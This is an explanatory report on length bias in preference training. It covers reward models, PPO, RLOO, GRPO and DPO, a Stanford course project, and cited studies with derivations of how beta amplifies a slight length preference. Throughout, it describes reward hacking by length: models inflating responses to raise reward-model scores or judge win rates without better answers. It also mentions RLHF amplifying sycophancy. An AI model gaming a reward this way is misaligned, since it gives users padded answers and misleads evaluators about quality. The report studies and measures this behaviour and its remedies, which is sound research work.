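# Length bias in small preference-trained models

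## What are length bias and a small preference-training pipeline?

Preference training is a late stage in making a chat model. Developers take a language model that can continue text, train it on examples of good answers, and then adjust it using comparisons in which a person or another model has picked the better of two answers to the same question. The model's answers usually improve, but they also tend to get longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on three quite different sets of comparisons, and the answers got longer in all three cases.

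It is not obvious whether a student who trains a much smaller model on one rented graphics processor (GPU) will see the same thing. A small model may be too weak to learn a preference for length, or it may learn little else. This matters to anyone who runs such a project or reads about one, because longer answers can raise a score without being better. Here, a small pipeline means preference training of a model with at most about three billion parameters, on public data and one or a few GPUs. The smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, is near the bottom of that range.

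### Bias, exploitation and useful detail

Length bias is the tendency of raters, datasets, reward models or judges to favour longer responses more than their content warrants. Length exploitation occurs when a trained model raises its reward or win rate by writing more, without a matching gain in quality.

Neither term covers extra detail that a reader wants. Suppose someone asks how to recover a deleted file. An answer that adds what to do if the recycle bin is already empty is longer and better, and a rater who picks it shows no bias. An answer that restates the question and closes with an offer of further help is only longer. Singhal and colleagues accept that optimising for length may be legitimate when it comes with a more informative answer. Most of the difficulty is therefore in applying the words "beyond what their content warrants", because a token count doesn't show whether the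 extra length is useful.

A small length bias in the preference data can lead to a larger one in the trained model. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained models on two human preference datasets that only slightly favour longer answers. The models' answers were longer on average than both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data.

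Published papers use these terms more loosely. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) uses "length bias" for a property of reward models, whereas *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses it for a model's outputs becoming too long during training. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) treats "length bias" and "length exploitation" as synonyms, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) uses the term "length hacking". Anyone comparing papers has to check whether each paper measured the reward model or the model that generates the text.

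### From a base model to a reward model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of these, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $|y|$ is its number of tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), adjusts $\theta$ to maximize this sum on example responses. The loss usually excludes the prompt's own tokens. Later stages all start from the resulting SFT model.

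The next step is to collect preference pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a recipe in which the SFT model writes two responses to each prompt and people mark the one they prefer. The chosen response is $y_w$ (for "win") and the rejected one is $y_l$ (for "lose"). Small pipelines mostly download public pairs instead. Other models wrote those responses, so the text differs from what the student's model would write.

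To turn choices into scores, almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring one response depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

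The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to". A reward gap of zero gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response about a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and a gap of 0.1 gives it about 52.5 percent. Adding the same number to every response's reward for one prompt leaves the gaps unchanged, so rewards are comparable only within a prompt. The model remains the default, although Raheja and Pochhi note that real preferences break its assumptions, for example by forming cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A).

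A reward model is a network $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, that estimates the hidden reward. It often starts as a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it. The loss falls whenever the chosen response's score pulls ahead of the rejected one's, for whatever reason. If chosen responses are longer somewhat more often than not, then a reward model that adds a little for length will, other things equal, fit the pairs better than one that does not. *Beyond Reward Hacking* traces length bias to exactly this sort of incidental correlation, and suggests that annotators may link length with thoroughness without noticing.

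### Reinforcement learning with a leash

With a reward model in hand, the trainer lets the language model write its own responses and pushes it towards those that score well. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the trained model has moved from it. It is estimated by sampling responses from the trained model and averaging the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability for each response to the reference model's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized, so a smaller $\beta$ permits larger changes. The penalty is used because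 a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. Raheja and Pochhi attribute length hacking to a biased reward model combined with a penalty too weak to contain it.

Small experiments often use one of three algorithms for this stage. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) uses an additional network, the critic, to estimate how much better each token turned out than expected, and clips its updates to keep each change to the model small. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) also samples a group of responses, but subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

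The choice of training method often depends on memory. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) note in *Back to Basics* that PPO has to hold up to four models in memory at once: the one being trained, the reference, the critic and the reward model. RLOO drops the critic, which partly explains its appeal on a student's budget.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, removes both the separate reward model and the sampling. The derivation begins with the fact that the objective above has an exact solution for any reward $r$:

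$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best model, $\pi^*$, takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the results sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But solve the equation for $r$ and the awkward constant becomes an added term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, that is the same for both responses to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences, so the term cancels. What is left, with the model in training standing in for $\pi^*$, is the implicit reward:

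$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

In words, it is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the trained and the reference model's probability of a response. The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with this quantity in place of $r_\phi$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

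Training raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, giving the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward currently misranks.

The implicit reward depends on response length, even without an explicit length term, because the log-probability is a sum over tokens. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training makes every token 5 percent more probable than it was under the reference model, the implicit reward is about 1 for a 200-token response but about 0.24 for a 50-token response. Some later losses divide by length to correct for this.

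Unlike reinforcement learning, DPO computes its loss from fixed text, and the model writes nothing during training, so a student can see a healthy loss curve whatever the length of the model's answers. DPO also has no explicit penalty to keep the model near the reference at each step. Raheja and Pochhi point out that the divergence constraint holds only at the optimum, and they give this as one reason DPO overfits easily.

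### How a response ends

A response ends when the model produces the end-of-sequence token, a special symbol in its vocabulary. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, show it as the last token in the sequence that the model predicts. The model learns to predict it from examples, as it does any other token. The length of an answer therefore depends on how much probability the model gives this token at each position.

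A padding mistake can accidentally make a model long-winded. Sequences in a training batch must have equal length, so programmers pad the shorter ones and exclude the padding from the loss. Many use the end-of-sequence token as padding. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which describes a rebuild of an OpenAI summarisation pipeline with open Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, advises against this. The loss then also excludes the token that marks the real end of each example, so the model never learns to stop and often runs on, even though no preference for length has entered its training. Code that masks by position instead of by token should avoid this problem.

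Qwen models, a popular choice for small projects, need care with the end-of-sequence token. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a documentation page for the training library TRL, tells users of Qwen2.5 base models to set this token to the marker that closes a turn in the chat format, so that responses terminate correctly.

The generation cap is the maximum number of tokens a model may produce during training or evaluation. It prevents endless output but distorts length measurements, because an answer that reaches the cap is counted as that length even if it would have continued. Huang and colleagues capped summaries at 53 tokens, the length of the longest reference summary. They describe a rule that gives any summary without an end token a fixed score of −1. The rule encourages the model to finish. It also provides a usable score for unfinished summaries, since their reward model's score is meaningful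 only at the end token. In one of the three settings that Singhal and colleagues studied, answers were already close to the limit before reinforcement learning began, leaving little room for them to get longer.

Mean length alone can thus mislead in either direction. A tight cap hides growth, and a few answers that never stop can raise the mean even if typical answers are no longer than before. An easy remedy is to also track the mean length of completions that ended properly. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists both means among the quantities the library logs during online training.

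### A course project as the worked case

The default final project in Stanford University's 2025 deep reinforcement learning course, CS224R, was a small preference-training pipeline. Its specification, *RL Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, requires students to start from Qwen2.5-0.5B Base, a half-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and not from the version Alibaba had already tuned for chat. Each student got $100 in cloud credits to cover both the project and the homework. Stanford estimated that this would buy more than 200 hours of GPU time, depending on the GPU.

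Students first run SFT on a filtered part of SmolTalk, a collection of chat responses from GPT-4o. The SFT model becomes the reference model for DPO on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs with AI-generated judgements. For RLOO, students train a reward model on UltraFeedback with the Bradley–Terry loss, then have the language model answer prompts from the same dataset. A second task, an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, uses a rule to check answers, so grading doesn't depend on a rater's preference for length.

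*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* plots the length differences between UltraFeedback's winning and losing responses and calls the distribution almost unbiased. This suggests that the dataset favours longer responses only weakly, if at all, though a distribution can look centred on zero and still have a mean some way off it. The pairs also come from outside the student's pipeline. When the model that generated the pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fitting the reference model to the preferred responses. Students who fine-tune on SmolTalk and go directly to UltraFeedback skip this step.

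Students evaluate their model by its win rate against Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the chat version they may not start from. They collect prompts and sample a response to each from both models. Stanford also calls this Qwen model a "reference model", but it has no part in the DPO loss. Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward, a reward model from Nvidia, scores both responses, and the win rate is the fraction of prompts on which the student's response scores higher. Stanford expected both DPO and RLOO to reach a win rate of at least 60 percent and to score better than the SFT model.

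In the specification, Stanford does not ask students to measure or control response length. It sets no generation cap and suggests no length penalty. One proposed extension, on training for several goals at once, lists fluency, coherence, factual correctness and style, but not brevity. Students choose which metrics to show in the interim report.

This omission matters more because the win rate counts a win by a hundredth of a point the same as a win by ten points. If the Nemotron model scores longer answers even slightly higher, they will win many of the close comparisons, and a student could reach 60 percent with better answers, longer ones, or some of each. To check for this, students could compare response lengths between their SFT model and the DPO or RLOO model trained from it, using the same prompts and token cap. The Instruct model is a poor baseline for length because it was trained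 separately and has its own habits. Students already had to submit the SFT, DPO and RLOO models for the interim report, and counting the tokens in responses they had already sampled would have taken very little work.

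## How much does preference training lengthen the responses of larger models?

When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT, it listed among the model's limitations that it was "often excessively verbose". OpenAI attributed this to trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and to over-optimisation, meaning that training had pushed the model too far towards an imperfect measure of quality.

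Three years later, Nvidia saw a similar symptom, probably with a different cause. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers and uses only about 3.2 billion of its 31.6 billion parameters for each token. During reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), its responses quickly grew longer. Most of the growth was in the reasoning, but the reward model judged only the final answer, so Nvidia does not call it reward hacking. The model was using more computation to try to improve its answers, although most of the prompts didn't need it.

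Nvidia's remedy compares the 16 responses that the model samples for each prompt:

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}, \qquad R_i = R_i^{\text{base}} + 0.5\,\tilde w_i^{\text{think}} + 0.5\,\tilde w_i^{\text{answer}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the length of response $i$'s reasoning or of its answer, and $\tilde w_i$ is $w_i$ minus the group's average. The shortest reasoning in the group therefore earns half a point more than the longest, on top of a quality score that runs from about 1 to 5. Nvidia can also give a bonus to the shortest reasoning and the shortest answer, but only if that response is among the best in its group. Responses are compared only with others to the same prompt, so they aren't penalized for a question that needs long reasoning. Verbosity fell by 30 percent during training, with no loss of accuracy.

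Current chat models differ greatly in how much they write. For *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) collected 304 prompts for which a very short response is enough. Some ask for a single fact ("Who wrote 1984?"), some ask for one line of code, and some contain no clear request. For each prompt, they wrote a minimal sufficient answer and counted how many characters longer a model's response was. They took the median for each kind of prompt and averaged the three medians.

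Among 76 models available by the end of 2025, the average excess ranged from 23 characters for gpt-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model from the same series as the original ChatGPT, to 1,427 for GLM-4.5. The later GLM-4.7 had an excess of only 66 characters, so verbosity can change a great deal between versions. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, but release date accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation (a correlation of 0.21).

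Borisov and colleagues did not test what caused the excess. Testing that requires comparing the same model before and after preference training, with everything else held fixed.

### Three datasets at seven billion parameters

Singhal and colleagues made this comparison with LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each experiment ran on two GPUs, and a PPO run took about 16 hours. This work fits the definition of a small pipeline except for the size of the model.

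The preference labels in their three datasets come from different sources. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open questions. For Stack, they took 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions on Stack Exchange and treated the answer with more upvotes in each pair as preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of dialogue responses that a language model wrote following instructions, such as "generate unhelpful outputs" for the rejected response.

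| Dataset | Pairs in which the longer response is chosen | Mean tokens after SFT | Mean tokens after PPO | Mean tokens after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 | 230 | 164 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203 | 257 | 248 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 | 94 | 68 |

PPO more than doubled the length of answers on WebGPT, and lengthened them by 59 percent on RLCD and 27 percent on Stack. DPO lengthened them by 64 percent on WebGPT, 15 percent on RLCD and 22 percent on Stack. The DPO figures come from a short appendix and don't establish which algorithm lengthens answers more, because the result depends on $\beta$. For instance, Park and colleagues got longer answers from DPO as they lowered $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.05.

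The data's tilt towards longer responses does not predict the growth. WebGPT has the weakest tilt and had the largest increase.

Responses were capped at 256 tokens during evaluation, so the Stack average is about as high as it could be. Singhal and colleagues note that PPO models trained on Stack tend to keep writing without limit. Two of the three Stack answers they print as examples break off mid-sentence. The true increase on Stack is probably larger than the table shows, and part of it may come from the models failing to stop.

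The same doubt applies to WebGPT, but less strongly. Its answers were limited to 156 tokens in training but averaged 230 at evaluation. An answer that hits the limit in training is rewarded without an ending, so the model gets little training in how to finish long answers. However, most of the WebGPT examples end naturally, which suggests that the model had learned to write more.

One of those examples shows how hard it is to separate length from quality. The model was asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. The SFT model picked paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, the model correctly picked iron nails and aluminium nails, then explained why a magnet would fail on each of the other three mixtures. The second answer is better and much longer, but most of the extra words did not contribute to the improvement.

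### How much of the reward gain came from length?

To put a number on this, Singhal and colleagues defined the non-length reward gain. They sorted responses from the SFT and PPO models into buckets 20 tokens wide, and compared the two models' average rewards within each bucket. They then averaged the differences, giving more weight to fuller buckets:

$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\text{PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\text{SFT}}\right)$$

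Here $n_b$ is the number of responses in bucket $b$ from both models together, $N$ is the total, and $\bar r_b$ is a model's average reward in that bucket.

Suppose half of a model's answers have 100 tokens and a reward of 0, while the other half have 200 tokens and a reward of 1. After training, all its answers have 200 tokens and a reward of 1.1. The average reward has risen from 0.5 to 1.1, a gain of 0.6. But the reward for 200-token answers rose by only 0.1, so one-sixth of the gain is independent of length. The rest came from the shift to 200-token answers, which already had a higher reward before training.

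On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82, and 0.02 of that gain (2 percent) remained when length was held fixed. The share of the gain that remained was 27 percent on RLCD and 53 percent on Stack.

The WebGPT figure is less reliable than it looks because PPO had lengthened the answers so much that few buckets held responses from both models. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together. The non-length share on WebGPT rose to only 15 percent, while the share was 19 percent on RLCD and 57 percent on Stack. Stack's high share partly reflects the cap on length, since a model at the cap can increase its reward only in other ways.

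A low non-length share does not by itself prove length exploitation, since some of the added text may be useful detail.

### A reward that only counts tokens

Singhal and colleagues next threw the reward model away. They ran PPO with a reward that depended on nothing but length:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|$$

This reward is highest when a response has exactly $L$ tokens, and they set $L$ to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. To compare models, they used AlpacaFarm, which simulates a crowd of human raters by having OpenAI models choose between two responses.

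The length-only model's win rate against the SFT model was 56 percent on WebGPT, 59 percent on Stack and 64 percent on RLCD. Standard PPO's win rates were 58, 58 and 63 percent. With 500 prompts per dataset, sampling error alone can produce differences of this size. By this judge's ratings, a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons was therefore barely better than counting tokens.

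The judge's preference for long answers probably doesn't fully explain the length-only PPO model's wins. In a further test, Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. On WebGPT these averaged 141 tokens and won only 48 percent of comparisons, whereas the length-only PPO model averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent. RLCD showed the same pattern, but on Stack the longest-of-eight answers won 57 percent. The comparison is harsh because the longest of eight samples is often rambling, but the judge evidently did not reward every kind of length.

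The KL penalty seems to matter. When Singhal and colleagues removed it from the length-only training, answers on RLCD grew from 98 to 163 tokens and the win rate dropped from 64 to 51 percent. They suspect that the penalty prevents repetition and other odd text, which leaves adding description as the easiest way to write more. If so, training on length alone can produce somewhat better answers by accident. A higher win rate over the SFT model is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned what its preference data were meant to teach.

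### Attempts to stop the growth

Several changes to PPO reduced the growth in response length. On WebGPT, tripling the KL coefficient cut the average from 230 tokens to 120, and leaving long samples out of the updates cut it to 127. Rescaling the rewards by their running mean and standard deviation gave an average of 128 tokens, and this model still won 49 percent of comparisons with standard PPO, though its responses were about 100 tokens shorter.

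The changes worked less well on the other datasets. On Stack, answers stayed at about 250 tokens whatever the change. On RLCD, the stronger KL penalty produced slightly longer answers than standard PPO, 97 tokens versus 94. An explicit length penalty made training fail on WebGPT and Stack, and omitting long samples made it fail on Stack and RLCD. Every run that worked still produced longer answers than the SFT model and a lower reward than standard PPO.

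Singhal and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt and measured the correlation between reward and length within each set. The average correlation was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.67 for RLCD and 0.55 for Stack. These correlations rank the datasets in the same order as their length growth under PPO, whereas the length imbalance in the data does not. This suggests that the reward models contribute to the growth, but three datasets are weak evidence, especially since the length cap restricted growth on one of them.

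They then tried to remove the bias at its source by balancing the data. For each length difference, such as 20 tokens, they discarded surplus pairs until the chosen response was longer than the rejected one in as many pairs as it was shorter.

Changing the preference data worked well on Stack. The reward model's correlation with length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and PPO then produced answers averaging 148 tokens, 55 fewer than the SFT model's 203. Standard PPO, with the same starting model and algorithm but the original preference data, had lengthened answers by at least 54 tokens. The judge preferred the shorter answers to standard PPO's in 57 percent of comparisons, whereas it had preferred the SFT model's answers to standard PPO's in only 42 percent.

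Balancing failed on WebGPT and RLCD. The WebGPT reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred response dropped from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, barely above chance, and Singhal and colleagues report no PPO result for it. On RLCD, the reward model's correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. PPO with this reward model produced answers averaging 82 tokens, still longer than the SFT model's, and they won only 44 percent of comparisons with standard PPO.

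To find out why a reward model would favour length after training on balanced data, Singhal and colleagues examined how reward models learn from individual pairs. Over five passes through the original data, they recorded the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. When the model scored the chosen response much higher, that response was usually the longer one, and when it scored the rejected response much higher, the rejected response was nearly always longer. Length appears to be easy to learn when the rest of the data is hard, so a few easy pairs may have a disproportionate effect on training. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, where the non-length share of the reward gain was also lowest.

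Accuracy improved only slightly when Singhal and colleagues trained reward models with 13 billion parameters, though a larger model might be expected to learn more from the difficult pairs.

Singhal and colleagues had more success adding training pairs that rank a rejected answer to the right question above a preferred answer to a different question. This trains the reward model to favor relevant answers, and it lowered the correlation with length on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. On WebGPT, PPO answers then averaged 139 tokens and did about as well as the standard ones. On RLCD, they averaged 112 tokens, longer than with the original reward model, and did worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a later design by Chen and colleagues that gives the reward model two outputs, one trained to correlate with length and the other trained not to. The second output's correlation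 with length falls to near zero, and it keeps most of its accuracy.

All three datasets reward helpfulness. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data, where a brief refusal is often the safest response. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO against it did not lengthen the answers, though they eventually became strange in other ways.

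### Newer models

Preference training can also lengthen the responses of newer and stronger models than LLaMA-7B. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO with an eight-billion-parameter reward model to two of Alibaba's Qwen3 chat models. On the prompts of Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses, the average response from Qwen3-8B grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

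Li and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B, which is only a little too large for a small pipeline, are more worrying. Its responses grew from 1,139 to 2,374 tokens, and its Arena-Hard-Auto score, which isn't adjusted for length, rose from 66.6 to 85.8. But its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

Li and colleagues then multiplied each reward by a factor that shrinks as a response gets longer relative to the others in its group. Trained this way, Qwen3-4B scored 85.9 on Arena-Hard-Auto with 1,377 tokens, and its adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose to 44.1. The thousand or so extra tokens from ordinary GRPO had not improved performance on either benchmark, which makes this one of the clearest published cases of length exploitation.

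DPO has a smaller effect in most reports. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found increases of 10 to 40 percent in models such as Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) applied DPO to Qwen3-8B while developing a model for internal use at the company T-Tech. The resulting model's mean response length rose from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens (49 percent) on a Russian version of Arena-Hard, and from 308 to 384 tokens (25 percent) on prompts from the company's own traffic. More than half of that traffic consists of classification tasks, which leave little to elaborate on.

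The measured increase also depends on the baseline. Qwen3-8B averaged 1,116 tokens on the Russian benchmark before SFT, and the DPO model averaged 85 percent more. SFT caused part of that increase, so comparing the DPO model with the original Qwen model would overstate the effect of preference training.

Rebalancing worked much less well for Tsymboi and colleagues than it had for Singhal and colleagues on Stack. Favouring pairs with shorter chosen responses only reduced the DPO model's average length from 2,064 to 2,010 tokens. GRPO with an unmodified reward model produced even longer responses, because the model learned to ask itself additional questions and answer them. Adding a length penalty and making the KL coefficient ten times as large reduced the average to 1,220 tokens, with a slightly higher benchmark score than DPO's.

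*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that in much of the unfiltered preference data for the open Olmo 3 models, the chosen response was longer than the rejected one. Controlling for length during DPO made the model's responses much shorter but somewhat lowered its benchmark performance at that stage. After the reinforcement learning that followed, however, the model trained with length control was better than the one trained without it.

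Preference training can also make responses too short. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model's writing sound more natural, using 240 preference pairs labelled by a language model. In about two-thirds of the pairs on which the judgements agreed, the chosen response was the shorter one. The prompt asked for about 300 characters, but after DPO the median response had 75. Balancing the dataset as a whole did not help. Responses stayed too short even when training used only pairs whose lengths differed by 30 characters or less, because the colloquial style that the labelling model chose also tended to be brief. The most successful fix added a small SFT term on the chosen responses to the DPO loss, which raised the median to 156 characters, about half the requested length.

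## Why can a slight preference for longer answers double a model's output?

In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH), one of the two datasets Park and colleagues used, preferred responses average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a gap of about 5 percent. Yet a model trained on these pairs with DPO can write answers about twice as long as either. Most of this increase comes from the coefficient β. Training in effect divides the learned reward by β. Park and colleagues set β between 0.05 and 0.5, which multiplies the reward by 2 to 20.

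### What dividing by beta does

The derivation of DPO started from the penalised objective's best model, π*, which multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β). *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof that this model is optimal, for a finite set of possible responses. In the notation used so far, the objective for any model π equals

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

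The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π is π*, so no other model can do as well.

If the reference model writes two responses equally often and their rewards differ by Δr, raters prefer the one with the higher reward with odds of exp(Δr) to 1, and the trained model writes it with odds of exp(Δr/β) to 1. With β = 1, the model would write the two responses in the same proportion as raters choose them. With β = 0.1, the model's odds are the raters' odds raised to the tenth power, so a preference of 53.6 percent (odds of 1.15 to 1) becomes 81 percent.

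The trained model depends on the size of the reward gap between answers as well as their ranking. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that multiplying a reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair identically and still produce different language models.

If a reward rises by s for each extra token, and depends on nothing else, the best model is

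$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{s\,|y|}{\beta}\Big)$$

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result while studying why trained models agree with users' false beliefs. When optimisation is weak, the average of any measurable behaviour changes by roughly its covariance with the reward, divided by β. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) For a reward that depends only on length, this gives

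$$\Delta L \approx \frac{s\,\mathrm{Var}(|y|)}{\beta}$$

where ΔL is the change in mean length and the variance is that of the reference model's responses to one prompt. A reference model that always wrote 80 tokens would leave training with nothing to amplify.

### From a dataset to a length slope

How large is s? Let d be the chosen response's length minus the rejected one's. A reward that depends only on length has to minimise −E[log σ(sd)], and setting the derivative to zero gives E[d σ(−sd)] = 0. When sd is small, σ(−sd) is close to 1/2 − sd/4, so

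$$s \approx \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[d]}{\mathbb{E}[d^2]}$$

The numerator measures how much longer chosen responses are than rejected ones on average. The denominator measures how much the two lengths in a pair differ, regardless of which response is longer. If the differences are large but mostly cancel out, length predicts the choice poorly and the slope is small.

A small slope doesn't guarantee small growth, however. Suppose the two responses in a pair vary independently, each with variance v, and the reference model's responses vary as much. Then E[d²] is about 2v and s is about E[d]/v. When this goes into the formula for ΔL, the variance cancels:

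$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}[d]}{\beta}$$

The average response grows by roughly the length gap between chosen and rejected responses divided by β. With β = 0.1, each token of that gap adds about ten tokens to the model's average output.

### Predictions for two datasets

Park and colleagues published the length statistics in the upper part of the table below, which cover HH and TL;DR, a set of human-judged summaries of Reddit posts. The slopes and predicted lengths in the lower part were calculated for this report from those statistics, assuming that the lengths of the two responses in a pair are independent.

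| | HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen: mean, median, standard deviation | 79.6, 57, 74.0 | 37.9, 36, 13.9 |
| Rejected: mean, median, standard deviation | 75.7, 51, 73.3 | 35.2, 34, 13.4 |
| Length slope s | 0.00072 | 0.0142 |
| Mean length before preference training | 78 | 37 |
| Predicted mean, β = 0.5 | 87 | 42 |
| Predicted mean, β = 0.1 | 175 | 63 |
| Predicted mean, β = 0.05 | no finite mean | 90 |

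Under the Bradley–Terry model, the HH slope gives a response that is 100 tokens longer only a 51.8 percent chance of being preferred. This preference is too small to notice when reading a sample of the pairs, but it is enough to more than double the output length at β = 0.1.

The simple rule predicts only 39 extra tokens for HH, whereas the table shows 98. The difference comes from the long tail. HH lengths have a standard deviation close to their mean and a median well below it, which roughly fits an exponential distribution: many short responses and a few very long ones. With a mean of m before training, the mean afterwards is

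$$\frac{m}{1 - s\,m/\beta}$$

The mean length grows without limit as β falls towards sm, which is about 0.056 for HH. Below that value, the factor exp(s|y|/β) rises with length faster than the reference probabilities fall, so there is no finite mean. In practice, the generation cap keeps the mean finite. If only responses of up to 512 tokens were possible, the mean at β = 0.05 would be about 290 tokens.

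TL;DR lengths are closer to a normal distribution, for which the slope adds sv/β to the mean. At β = 0.1, this adds 26 or 27 tokens, in line with the simple rule. But the result depends heavily on the few longest summaries, and the published statistics give little information about those. A gamma distribution with the same mean and variance has a slightly longer right tail, and it would raise the predicted mean from 63 tokens to about 133.

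The long tail also makes growth easier to notice than shrinkage. If HH raters had preferred shorter responses just as slightly, the mean at β = 0.1 would have fallen by 28 tokens, to about 50.

### What could make the estimate wrong?

The lengths of the two responses in a pair probably aren't independent, since a simple question tends to get two short answers. If their correlation were 0.5, E[d²] would be about half as large and the HH slope would double. At β = 0.1, the exponential formula would then give no finite mean.

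A second correction works against this one, because the optimum applies separately to each prompt, and responses to a single prompt vary less in length than responses across the whole dataset. In the simple rule, the variance drops out, so the two corrections cancel. The extra growth from the tail depends on the length distribution for a single prompt, which can't be inferred from the dataset totals. If that distribution has a shorter tail than an exponential distribution, growth on HH should be closer to 39 tokens than to 98.

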